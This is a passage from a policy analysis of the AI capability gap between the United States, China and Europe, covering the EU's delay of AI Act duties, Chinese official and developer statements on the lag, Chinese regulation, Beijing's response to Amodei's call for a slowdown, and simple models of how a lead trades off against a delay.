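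The Commission replied that it was simplifying the rules without lowering protection, and estimated that the whole package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The claim about protection was only partly convincing for the original proposal. A provider whose system is used in a high-risk area can decide that the system poses no significant risk and so is exempt from the high-risk duties. The Commission wanted to stop requiring such providers to record that decision in a public database, which would have made it much harder to notice companies that had wrongly exempted themselves. It also wanted to replace companies' duty to train staff with a duty on governments to encourage training.

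The EU's data-protection authorities opposed both changes in January 2026, and legislators largely sided with them. Companies must still register exempted systems, but on a shorter form, and they keep a weaker training duty. Legislators also added the ban on sexual images. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote, the final text keeps the Act's main provisions and its risk-based approach. This is accurate, but until December 2027, people treated unfairly by hiring or credit systems will have less protection than the EU promised in 2024.

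Some lawyers thought the EU had changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that the EU had only gained time. In 2027, companies will face nearly the same high-risk requirements, which she considers excessive. Her objection and the civil society groups' can both be right, because a delay leaves people unprotected in the meantime without making the eventual duties any lighter.

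### Regulation as a cause of the lag

The case for deregulation depends on rules having caused much of Europe's lag, but the AI Act came too late for that. It entered into force in August 2024, its first bans applied in February 2025, and model developers had no duties under it until August 2025. Europe produced three notable models in 2024, before anyone had to comply with the Act. Productivity began to slip in the mid-1990s. The EU's share of AI-related computing capacity was already under 4 percent in January 2020, more than a year before the Commission proposed the Act, according to data from the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026).

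A supporter of deregulation could answer that investors react to a law before it applies. In the same data, the EU's share was nearly 11 percent in December 2020 and much lower by 2025, after years of negotiation over the Act. But American companies were building data centres very quickly in those years, which would have reduced Europe's share under any rules.

The Omnibus also delays duties that have little to do with the number of models Europe produces. These high-risk duties apply to AI in uses such as hiring, or in products such as medical devices, and a company can train a frontier model without meeting any of them. Postponing them could help indirectly, if European businesses buy more AI and European developers earn more as a result. The EU did not change the duties that apply directly to model developers.

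The best evidence that European rules can hold back technology companies comes from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that European start-ups raised less money, in fewer funding rounds, relative to American ones after that date. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half.

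Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, found that the GDPR made data about 20 percent more expensive for European companies. Draghi used that estimate in his September speech. These studies make it hard to argue that regulation is harmless, and the fall in new apps supports the view that rules do much of their damage unseen, by deterring new products. But most apps depend on collecting user data, while a frontier developer's largest expense is computing power. The studies also measure only the GDPR's economic costs, not how well it protected privacy, which was its purpose.

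Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that regulation is not the main reason Europe lags in technology. She names four other causes. Differences in language, culture and national law make it hard for a start-up to grow across the EU. Capital markets are small and fragmented, so growing companies look for money in America. Harsh bankruptcy laws and a fear of failure discourage risky ventures. Europe also attracts fewer talented immigrants than the United States, where immigrants founded many of the leading technology companies.

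Bradford and the GDPR studies contradict each other less than their use in politics suggests. The studies estimate what one law changed, while Bradford asks what explains the whole gap. A law can do real damage and still explain little of a gap this large. Even if regulation had halved European AI investment, the 2025 total without it would have been about $42 billion, or 15 percent of the American figure. A single OpenAI funding round that year raised $40 billion, nearly twice the private AI investment in all of Europe.

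Britain is a rough comparison, since it has no equivalent of the AI Act but has kept data-protection rules close to the GDPR. It attracted $5.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, against $4.4 billion in France and $3.9 billion in Germany, and had 172 newly funded AI companies, about as many as those two countries together. Lighter rules may have helped, though London was a major centre for venture capital long before the Act. Britain produced one notable model that year, the same number as France, so freedom from the AI Act has evidently not been enough to put it near the frontier.

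Research on Europe's lag in frontier models points mainly to money and infrastructure. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, names a shortage of European capital as the main cause. It adds that until recently developers had to train each model at a single site, and that no European site has enough power for this. Europe's stock of chips is also small and scattered, and its governments find it hard to agree on where to put more. The study examines whether developers could instead train one model across several sites.

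The European think tank interface doubts that more chips would help much on their own. It argues that the Commission treats a lack of computing power as the main problem and overlooks demand. The largest American and Chinese computing centres each have one or a few customers that need huge capacity. Europe has few such customers, so its gigafactories would have to attract some or serve many smaller users. If interface is right, rules on the use of AI deserve more attention than rules on models, because a bank or manufacturer that is unsure of its legal duties may put off buying AI.

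The best economic argument for the Omnibus is that unclear rules discourage companies from buying AI, but the evidence for this is thin. In Stanford HAI's survey data for 2025, China and Europe had the largest increases in the share of organisations using AI. Unclear rules may have slowed some purchases, but they did not stop European companies from adopting AI.

### How a follower's choices differ

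Unlike American advocates of racing, European legislators have little reason to fear losing a lead through strict rules on frontier models, because few frontier developers are European. They also have less power to slow AI down by restraining their own companies, since frontier AI would advance almost as fast without those companies.

The EU has a large market, and a company that sells a general-purpose model there must meet the Act's duties no matter where it trained the model. This lets the EU influence developers it could not compete with. The European Commission writes in *AI Act*, its web page on the law, that the Act "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". This influence is limited because a developer that finds the duties too heavy can release its models later in Europe or not at all, and European customers would then fall further behind.

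The Omnibus suits a region that lags in AI, because it delayed duties that would have burdened European manufacturers, banks and employers and kept duties that fall mostly on American and Chinese developers. Legislators may not have planned this, since the duties on models already applied and developers had a code of practice to follow. Still, the EU has more room than Washington to be strict about frontier models, because it can regulate them with less harm to its own industry.

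Being behind also makes it cheaper to wait, because European companies can get most of the benefit of frontier models by buying access to American ones or downloading Chinese open-weight ones, without paying to develop their own. This is a reasonable way for Europe to use AI as long as the suppliers remain willing and able to sell, though an American politician who treats a shrinking lead as a security threat would find it unacceptable.

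That condition is the best reason for Europe to want frontier models of its own. When the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, European customers' access depended on a decision their governments had no say in. The AI Act can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but it can't require anyone to offer one there. Europe would need computing power, capital and customers to secure a supply, and the Omnibus provides none of these.

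## How Chinese policy debate uses the gap

DeepSeek wrote in April 2026 that its newest model trailed the best ones by three to six months, but within a few months its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had reportedly told investors that the company was 12 to 18 months behind. People in the Chinese debate who want chips, money or time tend to stress the lag, while those who want to show that American restrictions have failed, or that other countries should use Chinese models, stress how small it has become.

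### Xi Jinping and the planners

On 25 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party. Their only previous session on AI was in 2018. According to a summary by the official news agency, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said that China had made a comprehensive leap in AI but "must face disparities head-on". The summary includes no figure for the gap and no comparison of models. Xi called for breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and for concentrated effort on advanced chips and foundational software, so that China would control its own computing system. He counted data, industry and a huge market among China's strengths.

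Xi was addressing officials, who treat such speeches as guidance on what to fund and whom to favour. In his newsletter Sinocism, Bill Bishop called the passage on chips more bad news for Nvidia in China. He was right, because a year later Washington had approved sales of the H200 and Beijing was refusing most of the deliveries. A government that cared only about catching up quickly in AI models would presumably have taken the chips. Xi responded to the gap by seeking to end China's dependence on foreign chips, even if that means slower progress for now.

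The Party's recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026–2030) followed the same line. They called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in fields including integrated circuits and foundational software, and backed AI Plus, the national plan to spread AI through the whole economy. A panel including executives from Tencent and Moonshot AI discussed AI Plus at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the panellists broadly agreed that China treats AI as a way to raise productivity, not as a race for computing power, ever-larger models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities in all areas.

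That description makes a lag at the frontier look unimportant, which is convenient for China because it is behind. It is also only partly accurate, since Xi's remarks suggest that he cares who leads in AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates him as wanting China to "win superiority" in AI, while Bishop's version uses the milder "gain the advantage".

China's planners worry about waste as well as speed. In August 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, warned against disorderly competition in AI and promised more support for private "dark horses" (Fortune, 2025). Fu, Yakefu and Trevellin write in *China's AI Policies* that the central government does more than Washington to coordinate companies.

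In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a Renmin University professor who often talks with officials at the planning agency, urged China to secure markets in countries between the two powers as cheaply as possible, "even at a loss if necessary". His subtitle, "Encircling the Cities From the Countryside", refers to Mao Zedong's strategy of winning rural areas before attacking the cities. A country that trails in AI can pursue such a plan as long as its models are good enough and cheap.

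### What developers tell engineers

DeepSeek's technical reports are the most regular Chinese statements about the gap between Chinese and American models. DeepSeek writes them for engineers and potential customers, who can download the models and check the claims. DeepSeek-V3 was the first open model to score above 85 percent on Arena-Hard, a test in which another AI model judges the answers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says this "significantly bridges the performance gap" between open and closed models, which is a different gap from the one between the two countries.

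A year later, DeepSeek was more specific about its weaknesses. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported results comparable to GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks but listed three ways the model fell short of closed models such as Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. The model had less world knowledge because DeepSeek had used less training compute. It also needed more tokens to produce answers of the same quality and was worse at complex tasks. DeepSeek planned to address the knowledge gap by scaling up pretraining compute, which is hard for a company that can't freely buy chips.

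The estimate of three to six months comes from DeepSeek's V4 report of April 2026. Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, quoted the passage, which places V4 "marginally short" of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks that DeepSeek ran itself. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* noted the company's estimate but said the model felt further behind. CAISI's estimate of eight months supports this impression.

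### What they tell investors and Beijing

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu (now Z.ai) held a summit in Beijing where several leading developers spoke unusually frankly. ChinaTalk published an abridged translation of a transcript as *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, said that recent open releases had led some people to think China had overtaken the United States. He thought that "our gap might still be widening", since American models are mostly closed. He also thought Chinese developers were working on open models partly to make themselves feel good.

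The moderator then asked how likely it was that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI in three to five years. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called this a dangerous question, because speakers at such events aren't supposed to be discouraging. He put the chance at 20 percent, which he considered very optimistic. He said American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's, and that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of it into research on next-generation models, while his team used most of its compute just to deliver what it had promised.

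Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who had worked at OpenAI, rated the chances as quite high. He said Chinese teams could quickly reproduce any method once somebody had proved it worked, and often improved on it. But he said the outcome depended on whether China could build its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and whether its researchers would take on unsolved problems. He also thought China put too much weight on leaderboards. Claude might not top the programming rankings, he said, but everyone knew it was one of the most usable models. If he is right, a gap that looks small in scores may be larger in practice.

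These men were speaking to researchers and investors, and indirectly to Beijing. Tang suggested that the government could help give people like Lin more time for real innovation, and the moderator closed by asking for more capital and compute, so the complaints about a shortage were also requests for funds. But Tang's remark is more credible than a routine plea for support, because Zhipu had just gone public and the founder of a newly listed company doesn't usually volunteer that he may be falling further behind.

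Liang's remarks are more detailed, but DeepSeek has not confirmed that the minutes recording them are authentic. Zhang Yushuo described the minutes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. They cover a meeting for DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised about $7 billion. According to the minutes, Liang attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to computing power. He said DeepSeek had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of the compute of leading American companies and wanted to cut its lag from 12–18 months to 3–6 months. He estimated that the largest models had roughly 800 billion active parameters (those a model uses for each token), while China's best had tens of billions. DeepSeek could not have afforded to train a model that large even if it had spent all the new money on compute.

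Liang's figures are at least consistent with each other. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a quarter each year, as Amodei guessed, a company with a twentieth of the leader's compute would lag by about 26 months. If they cut it to a tenth, the lag would be about 16 months, which is within Liang's range.

The minutes also put DeepSeek's computing resources at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. In early 2025, SemiAnalysis had estimated that the company had about 50,000, and Amodei relied on that estimate when he argued that DeepSeek had never been very short of chips. The two figures may count different things, but if they count the same things, DeepSeek built R1 with much less computing power than Amodei supposed.

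Liang was raising money, so he had reason to present the gap as something money and chips could close. His investors included a state AI fund, which meant he was also speaking to part of the Chinese government. He does not seem to have meant the remarks for Washington, where supporters of chip controls could use them as evidence that the controls work. A founder may be willing to tell Chinese officials and investors that the country is a year or more behind, but not want the remark to spread online. After posts about the meeting went viral in July, DeepSeek suspended talks on a second funding round, partly because the reports frustrated Liang, according to people cited by Fortune (2026).

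### A gap of about 3 percent

In October, two and a half months after Liang's remarks spread, the English-language state newspaper China Daily reported that the gap had shrunk to around 3 percent. It took the figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, whose analyst was writing for investors and thought the trend could help Chinese companies gain global market share. China Daily also cited Yu Xiaohui, former president of a government research academy, who said Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign rivals in basic abilities and could be better at tasks in Chinese.

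The newspaper also reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had processed about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days on OpenRouter, more than any other model on the service, which gives developers access to many companies' models. That shows V4.1 Flash is popular with developers who shop around, probably in large part because of its low prices, but it is weak evidence about who has the most capable model.

The 3 percent gap and the complaints about compute can both be accurate. The percentage compares the scores of models already released, while Liang and Lin were talking about what it takes to produce the next ones. Yao's account of how Chinese teams work connects the two. If they can reproduce a proven method with far less compute, they can stay close in the rankings but would still struggle to develop new methods first. V4.1 Flash also came out after Liang spoke, so DeepSeek may have caught up somewhat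 since then.

State media use near parity mainly to argue that American restrictions don't work. The nationalist tabloid Global Times reported in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, more than the American share, and that Chinese open models kept gaining ground despite the restrictions. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told the newspaper that nobody could exclude China from the global AI ecosystem any longer. The argument is convincing for open weights, which export rules can't recall once they are released, but much weaker for chips, since leading Chinese developers have trained models on American hardware in other countries.

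Chinese scholars are more willing to concede that the restrictions hurt. In an analysis of American chip policy, Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) described Washington's case-by-case approvals as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and denying China a stable supply of computing power that could help close the gap. Like Liang, CGAIG assumes that more chips would bring China closer.

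The narrowing gap is also useful in diplomacy, because an offer to share technology is more attractive when the technology is nearly the best available. Reporting from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Zheng (2026) wrote in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* that Beijing was promoting open-source and "inclusive" AI as an argument for its vision of global governance.

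### Binding rules but no general AI law

Chinese AI developers also face regulation, though American advocates of racing sometimes write as though only American developers did. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. In practice this works much like approval before launch. The companies are also responsible for illegal content their services produce. Separate rules cover recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and since September 2025 providers have had to label AI-generated content.

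This system looks somewhat like the "FDA for AI" that David Sacks warned would make the United States lose the race, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier while complying with it. But the comparison is limited, because the measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't delay training. They also deal mainly with what a chatbot tells its users, and much less with whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

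China still has no comprehensive AI law. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in 2023, and delegates to the National People's Congress, the national legislature, have proposed such a law. Changhao, in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, found no meaningful news of a comprehensive law in the legislature's year-end reports. Legislators instead amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Werner (2025), in *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*, called this a strategic shift away from a stand-alone law. The amendments, in force since January 2026, promise state support for algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure, and call for ethical norms and closer monitoring of risk.

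Official language changed during 2026. In its annual report in March, the legislature promised only further research on AI legislation, according to China Daily. In its own plan for the year, the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*. In November, after a planning agency press conference on the five-year plan, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. Promises to accelerate commit the government to little, and none of these announcements came with a draft.

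Being behind is a plausible reason for the delay, but this is an inference. *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (Cao, 2025) reports that Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the legislature's legal affairs commission, said the aim was a better balance between development and security. He did not mention American models. Still, a government that has told its ministries to catch up has an obvious reason not to burden AI companies. The timing also fits, since officials began to promise faster legislation in the year when Chinese models came closest to American ones.

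But 2026 also brought much more capable and more alarming models. In a journal article that spring, Wang Hongyu, an official at the same commission, set out new priorities for an AI law, which MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) linked to growing risks. Greater danger explains the change in language at least as well as greater confidence does. The EU's own delay also suggests caution about how much the gap explains, since the immediate reason for that delay was late technical standards.

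Officials consult experts and publish their views openly, so scholars have some influence over what comes next, though the Party makes the final decisions. An article on the website of CGAIG described academics, companies and officials working closely together on AI rules, and quoted the centre's secretary-general, Yao Xu, as saying that Chinese policymaking "isn't a black box". China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) carried an interview from Legal Daily, an official newspaper, in which law professors discussed the planned legislation.

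### Chinese reasons for caution

Xi's 2025 speech was about safety as well as catching up. He spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and wanted systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. In 2026 the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. These officials may be thinking of threats to the Party's control as much as of models that escape human control, and a system to detect dangerous models early would be useful against both.

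Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model initially withheld from the public for fear of misuse, showed how closely Chinese worries about risk and about American power are connected. A commentary in China-US Focus described the model as a watershed in cybersecurity that came as regulators around the world were falling behind. It argued that the most immediate result would be to entrench the technological dominance of whoever had the model. For a country that is behind in AI, a dangerous American model is both a safety problem and a reason to build its own.

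Developers are divided. At the January summit, the computer scientist Zhang Bo said that people want AI to take on ever more complex tasks but fear that it could surpass them. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told the same audience that fear must not stop progress, and that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation.

In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code for DeepSeek, published a widely read post about why he keeps building systems that he expects to match or surpass his own work within a year. He argued that if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies' models would still advance and end his career, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". American researchers often give the same reason for carrying on. Liu also said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI with the most advanced AI and wanted it to be open and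 cheap for everyone. Irene Zhang (2026) translated the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* and found the reaction on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supportive.

Fudan University's analysis of the Stanford survey argues for caution by warning of a "measurement crisis", in which outsiders are losing the ability to check what the most advanced systems can do. Its evidence includes near-perfect scores on some popular benchmarks and a fall in the average score, from 58 to 40 in 2025, on an index of how openly developers describe their models. The same analysis treats Stanford's 2.7 percent figure as proof that the gap between the countries has essentially closed. But if the tests no longer measure real differences between the best models, they can't show that this gap has closed.

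### Beijing's response to the call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the leading American companies to slow down and Washington to keep its chip controls. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that all parties should work together on AI, and that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

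Some coverage attributed a harsher reply to the Commerce Ministry, apparently by mistake. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quoted the ministry as calling the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. But the ministry used almost the same words on 9 September, three days before the essay, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry was rejecting an American security advisory that accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It considered distillation a normal technical and commercial matter, and accused Washington of seeking a "computing power monopoly".

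A Global Times editorial attacked the essay as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, as The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported. Experts then developed the argument in a news story that People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, republished in English as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that cheap Chinese open models threaten Anthropic's business.

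They quote Amodei fairly. He wrote that his measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Chinese readers can therefore see from his own words that containment is part of the plan. But his concern about safety need not be a pretext. He wants the lead partly so that American companies can be careful without falling behind, and he accepted outside evaluators at Anthropic before any competitor had to.

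The newspaper's reporters also looked for a commercial motive. They listed Anthropic's recent computing deals, including two worth $35 billion and $45 billion, and noted that news of its plans to go public had emerged the day before the essay. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology institute in Beijing, said the companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. The reporters supported this by quoting David Sacks, who opposes a slowdown because he wants the United States to beat China. The computing deals are consistent with a proposal that would let companies keep training models, but they are a fair reason to ask for proof of restraint.

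Later that month, the Global Times cited the capability gap in an article that the Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). In it, experts attributed both the slowdown proposal and American officials' refusal of a moratorium to anxiety about competition from China. To show that the anxiety had a basis, the article cited Stanford's 2.7 percent figure as an overall performance gap, although it is a difference in Arena ratings. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, predicted that no company would really slow down. Because the experts' explanation fits both a call to slow down and a refusal to do so, it does little to explain why anyone chose either. Irene Zhang argues that analysts in Beijing tend to explain Americans' behaviour by their balance sheets and polls, and so underrate how sincerely many Americans hold their beliefs.

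A slowdown that bound only American companies would help China catch up, but Beijing objects to the terms Amodei attached to one. Under his proposal, China would have fewer chips now and would later be asked to limit its own progress, while the United States kept a longer lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is what safety cooperation would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. American advocates of a slowdown have not answered that question well.

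Xi had made his own offer at the Shanghai conference in July. He called for "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of a solo by one country, said that AI must stay under human control, and promoted a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 6 November, China's legislature ratified the agreement to establish it, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) described the organisation as an attempt to counterbalance American influence, and said that Beijing, like Washington, was focusing on who may have AI models and neglecting what the models do.

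The Fudan analysis suggests starting more modestly, with an agreement between China, the United States and Europe on how to test frontier models reliably. Its scholars think this is possible because all three have the same technical problem and testing is a less sensitive subject than chips or data. Joint testing would not require China or the United States to slow down or change its view of who is ahead. The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 already work together in this way, but China was not a partner in those tests.

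## Why one measurement supports opposite policies

David Sacks and Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, both said China might be three to six months behind, but Sacks wanted fewer rules for American developers and Khanna wanted more government testing. They could agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about policy, because policy recommendations also depend on other beliefs. The most important are how bad it would be to lose the lead, how much slowing development would reduce risk, how much policy can change the gap, and how the rival would respond.

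### The premises behind each policy

Anthropic's May 2026 paper gives an example of the possible consequences of losing the lead. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have been first to use a system that finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks. A lead of a few months is enough for that. Bauschard asked how a small advantage in models would become military domination, when a country also needs factories, minerals, engineers and allies. The answer probably depends on the field. A few months matter in hacking, where whoever finds a flaw first can exploit or fix it, but much less in shipbuilding.

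The case for chip controls also depends on when AI becomes powerful. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, traces Anthropic's argument for the controls to an assumption that this will happen soon. If AI takes at least a decade to have a major effect, the case for them is weaker.

People who want to slow down disagree about how much extra time would improve safety. In November, Amodei wrote that the risk of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, and rejected the idea that it is fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks an extra year or two could reduce the risk greatly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. For anyone who agrees with Lifland, leads of eight months and 24 months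 are both too short, and the case for an agreement with China is the same with either. Someone who thinks extra time would achieve nothing has no reason to slow down, however long the lead is.

Supporters of chip controls also have to assume that policy can change the size of the gap. In testimony to the Senate, Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. If he is wrong, the case for chip controls is much weaker, even if the gap is as wide as he believes. Arguments for lighter domestic rules to keep the United States ahead also assume that policy can affect the gap.

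The rival's response is the hardest to predict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a possible precedent. It cites scholars who think such framing has shaped Chinese regulation, and notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement. But the final rules were still strict, and officials may have relaxed the draft mainly to help the domestic economy.

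How China would react to American restraint is also unclear. Lifland wants an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal.

### Narrow and wide gaps

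With different premises, a narrow gap and a wide one can each support either policy.

| Gap | In favour of racing | In favour of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | There is no time to spare: even a short delay could lose the lead, and losing it would be disastrous. | Racing is now dangerous: with a rival so close, developers on both sides will skip safety work. |
| Wide | Press the advantage: a leader that keeps going may make its lead permanent. | The leader can afford to slow down and spend part of its lead on safety. |

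Sacks argues that there is no time to spare. Anthropic's paper describes the danger of a close race but proposes widening the gap, not slowing down. The two readings of a narrow gap are compatible. In the game-theory model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two evenly matched countries are the most tempted to cut corners, even if both expect the race to end badly.

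A wide gap leads to the same disagreement. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, by the advisory firm American Global Strategies, calls the race "America's to lose" and uses this to argue against heavy-handed intervention. Parrack (2026) thinks the United States is far enough ahead to slow down (*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*).

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, measures the lead in computing power and puts the American advantage at about nine to one. He argues that as AI does more of the research, a country can use extra computing power to run more AI researchers and experiments, so it could recover quickly from a delay. Lifland also favours a slowdown, but he measures the lead in months and finds it much too short. They disagree about whether the gap is wide largely because they measure it differently.

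### Whether advice changed with the readings

Advocates of lighter rules have given consistent advice. Senator Ted Cruz described AI as a race with China as early as autumn 2016, ArcaMax reported, six years before ChatGPT. Sacks's advice stayed the same when his estimate of the US lead grew. A lead of several years should change that advice, because a month spent on testing would then hardly matter. But those who want light rules because the United States is ahead would presumably still want them with a lead that long. To justify that position, they would need evidence about the rules' benefits and drawbacks.

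Support for chip controls also predates the narrow gap. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), an opinion article published two weeks before DeepSeek released R1, called for strong export controls. Amodei called for them again the week after the release. Supporters can attribute a narrow gap to loopholes and a wide one to the controls working, so neither gives them a reason to change their position. A better test is whether the gap widens after a policy change, such as the November rule on foreign data centres.

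Jensen Huang's opposition to chip bans has been just as steady. A growing lag should make him reconsider if Huawei still can't replace Nvidia.

Amodei now advises slowing down because progress has sped up and a swarm of AI agents carried out an attack, not because he has a new estimate of the American lead. The lead still limits what he is willing to do, since he wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing it. If the lead were much smaller, he should therefore want a shorter delay or more help from Beijing. Lifland would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China" if talks failed and China was determined to race, so the size of the lead would determine the speed.

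The EU would probably have delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties even if it had lagged less, though it might reconsider the duties on frontier models if it had its own developers at the frontier. China's leaders kept seeking independence from foreign chips as the gap shrank, and it is unclear whether the smaller gap prompted their promises to speed up an AI law.

Most outside estimates since R1 have put the lag between a few weeks and nine months, and on many reasonable premises the same policy is right across much of that range. Giving the same advice after the estimate changes is therefore not evidence of bad faith. But a new ranking also seldom gives anyone a good reason to change sides, even though all sides cite it.

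### How much lead a delay uses up

A simple formula shows how the size of the gap interacts with the other premises. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and stops improving its models for *d* months. The follower would normally make *d* months of progress in that time. But if a share *c* of its progress depends on the leader, for example because it learns from the leader's new models, it makes only (1 − *c*)*d* months of progress. The leader's remaining lead is:

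*L* − (1 − *c*)*d*

The following numbers are invented, with a delay of six months in each case. A negative result means that the follower has moved ahead.

| Lead before the delay | Follower independent (*c* = 0) | Half of the follower's progress depends on the leader (*c* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 2 months | −4 months | −1 month |

The leader can delay for up to *L*/(1 − *c*) without falling behind, where *L* is its lead and *c* is the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader. With an eight-month lead, that is eight months if the follower is independent and 16 if half of its progress depends on the leader. For the extra year that Amodei hopes for, *c* would have to be at least a third, and for two years at least two-thirds. Nobody knows the value of *c* for Chinese developers. It depends partly on how much they gain from distillation.

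The formula assumes the follower doesn't change its own efforts. If an independent follower reacted to the delay by working a third faster, it would make eight months of progress in six and eliminate an eight-month lead. If it agreed to work at half speed, the leader would keep five months of its lead, the same as with *c* = 0.5. Chip controls could also slow the follower, but only if they take effect during the delay.

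### When slowing down is worth it

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what it achieves as well as what it costs. The leader should slow down when:

harm avoided > added chance of losing the lead × cost of losing it

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and losing the lead would do 100. A six-month delay makes the catastrophe one percentage point less likely, which avoids 10 units of harm on average. With an eight-month lead, the delay makes losing the lead five percentage points more likely, which adds 5 units of harm on average, so the leader should slow down. With a two-month lead, the delay makes losing it 60 points more likely, which adds 60 units, so the leader should keep going.

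People who accept the same measurement of the gap can still choose opposite policies, because they may disagree about how much harm losing the lead would do or how much a delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Someone who thinks losing the lead would do only 10 units of harm would slow down even with the two-month lead, because the expected harm is then 6. Someone who keeps that harm at 100 but thinks the delay would make a catastrophe only a tenth of a percentage point less likely would keep going with either lead, because the delay avoids just 1 unit of harm.

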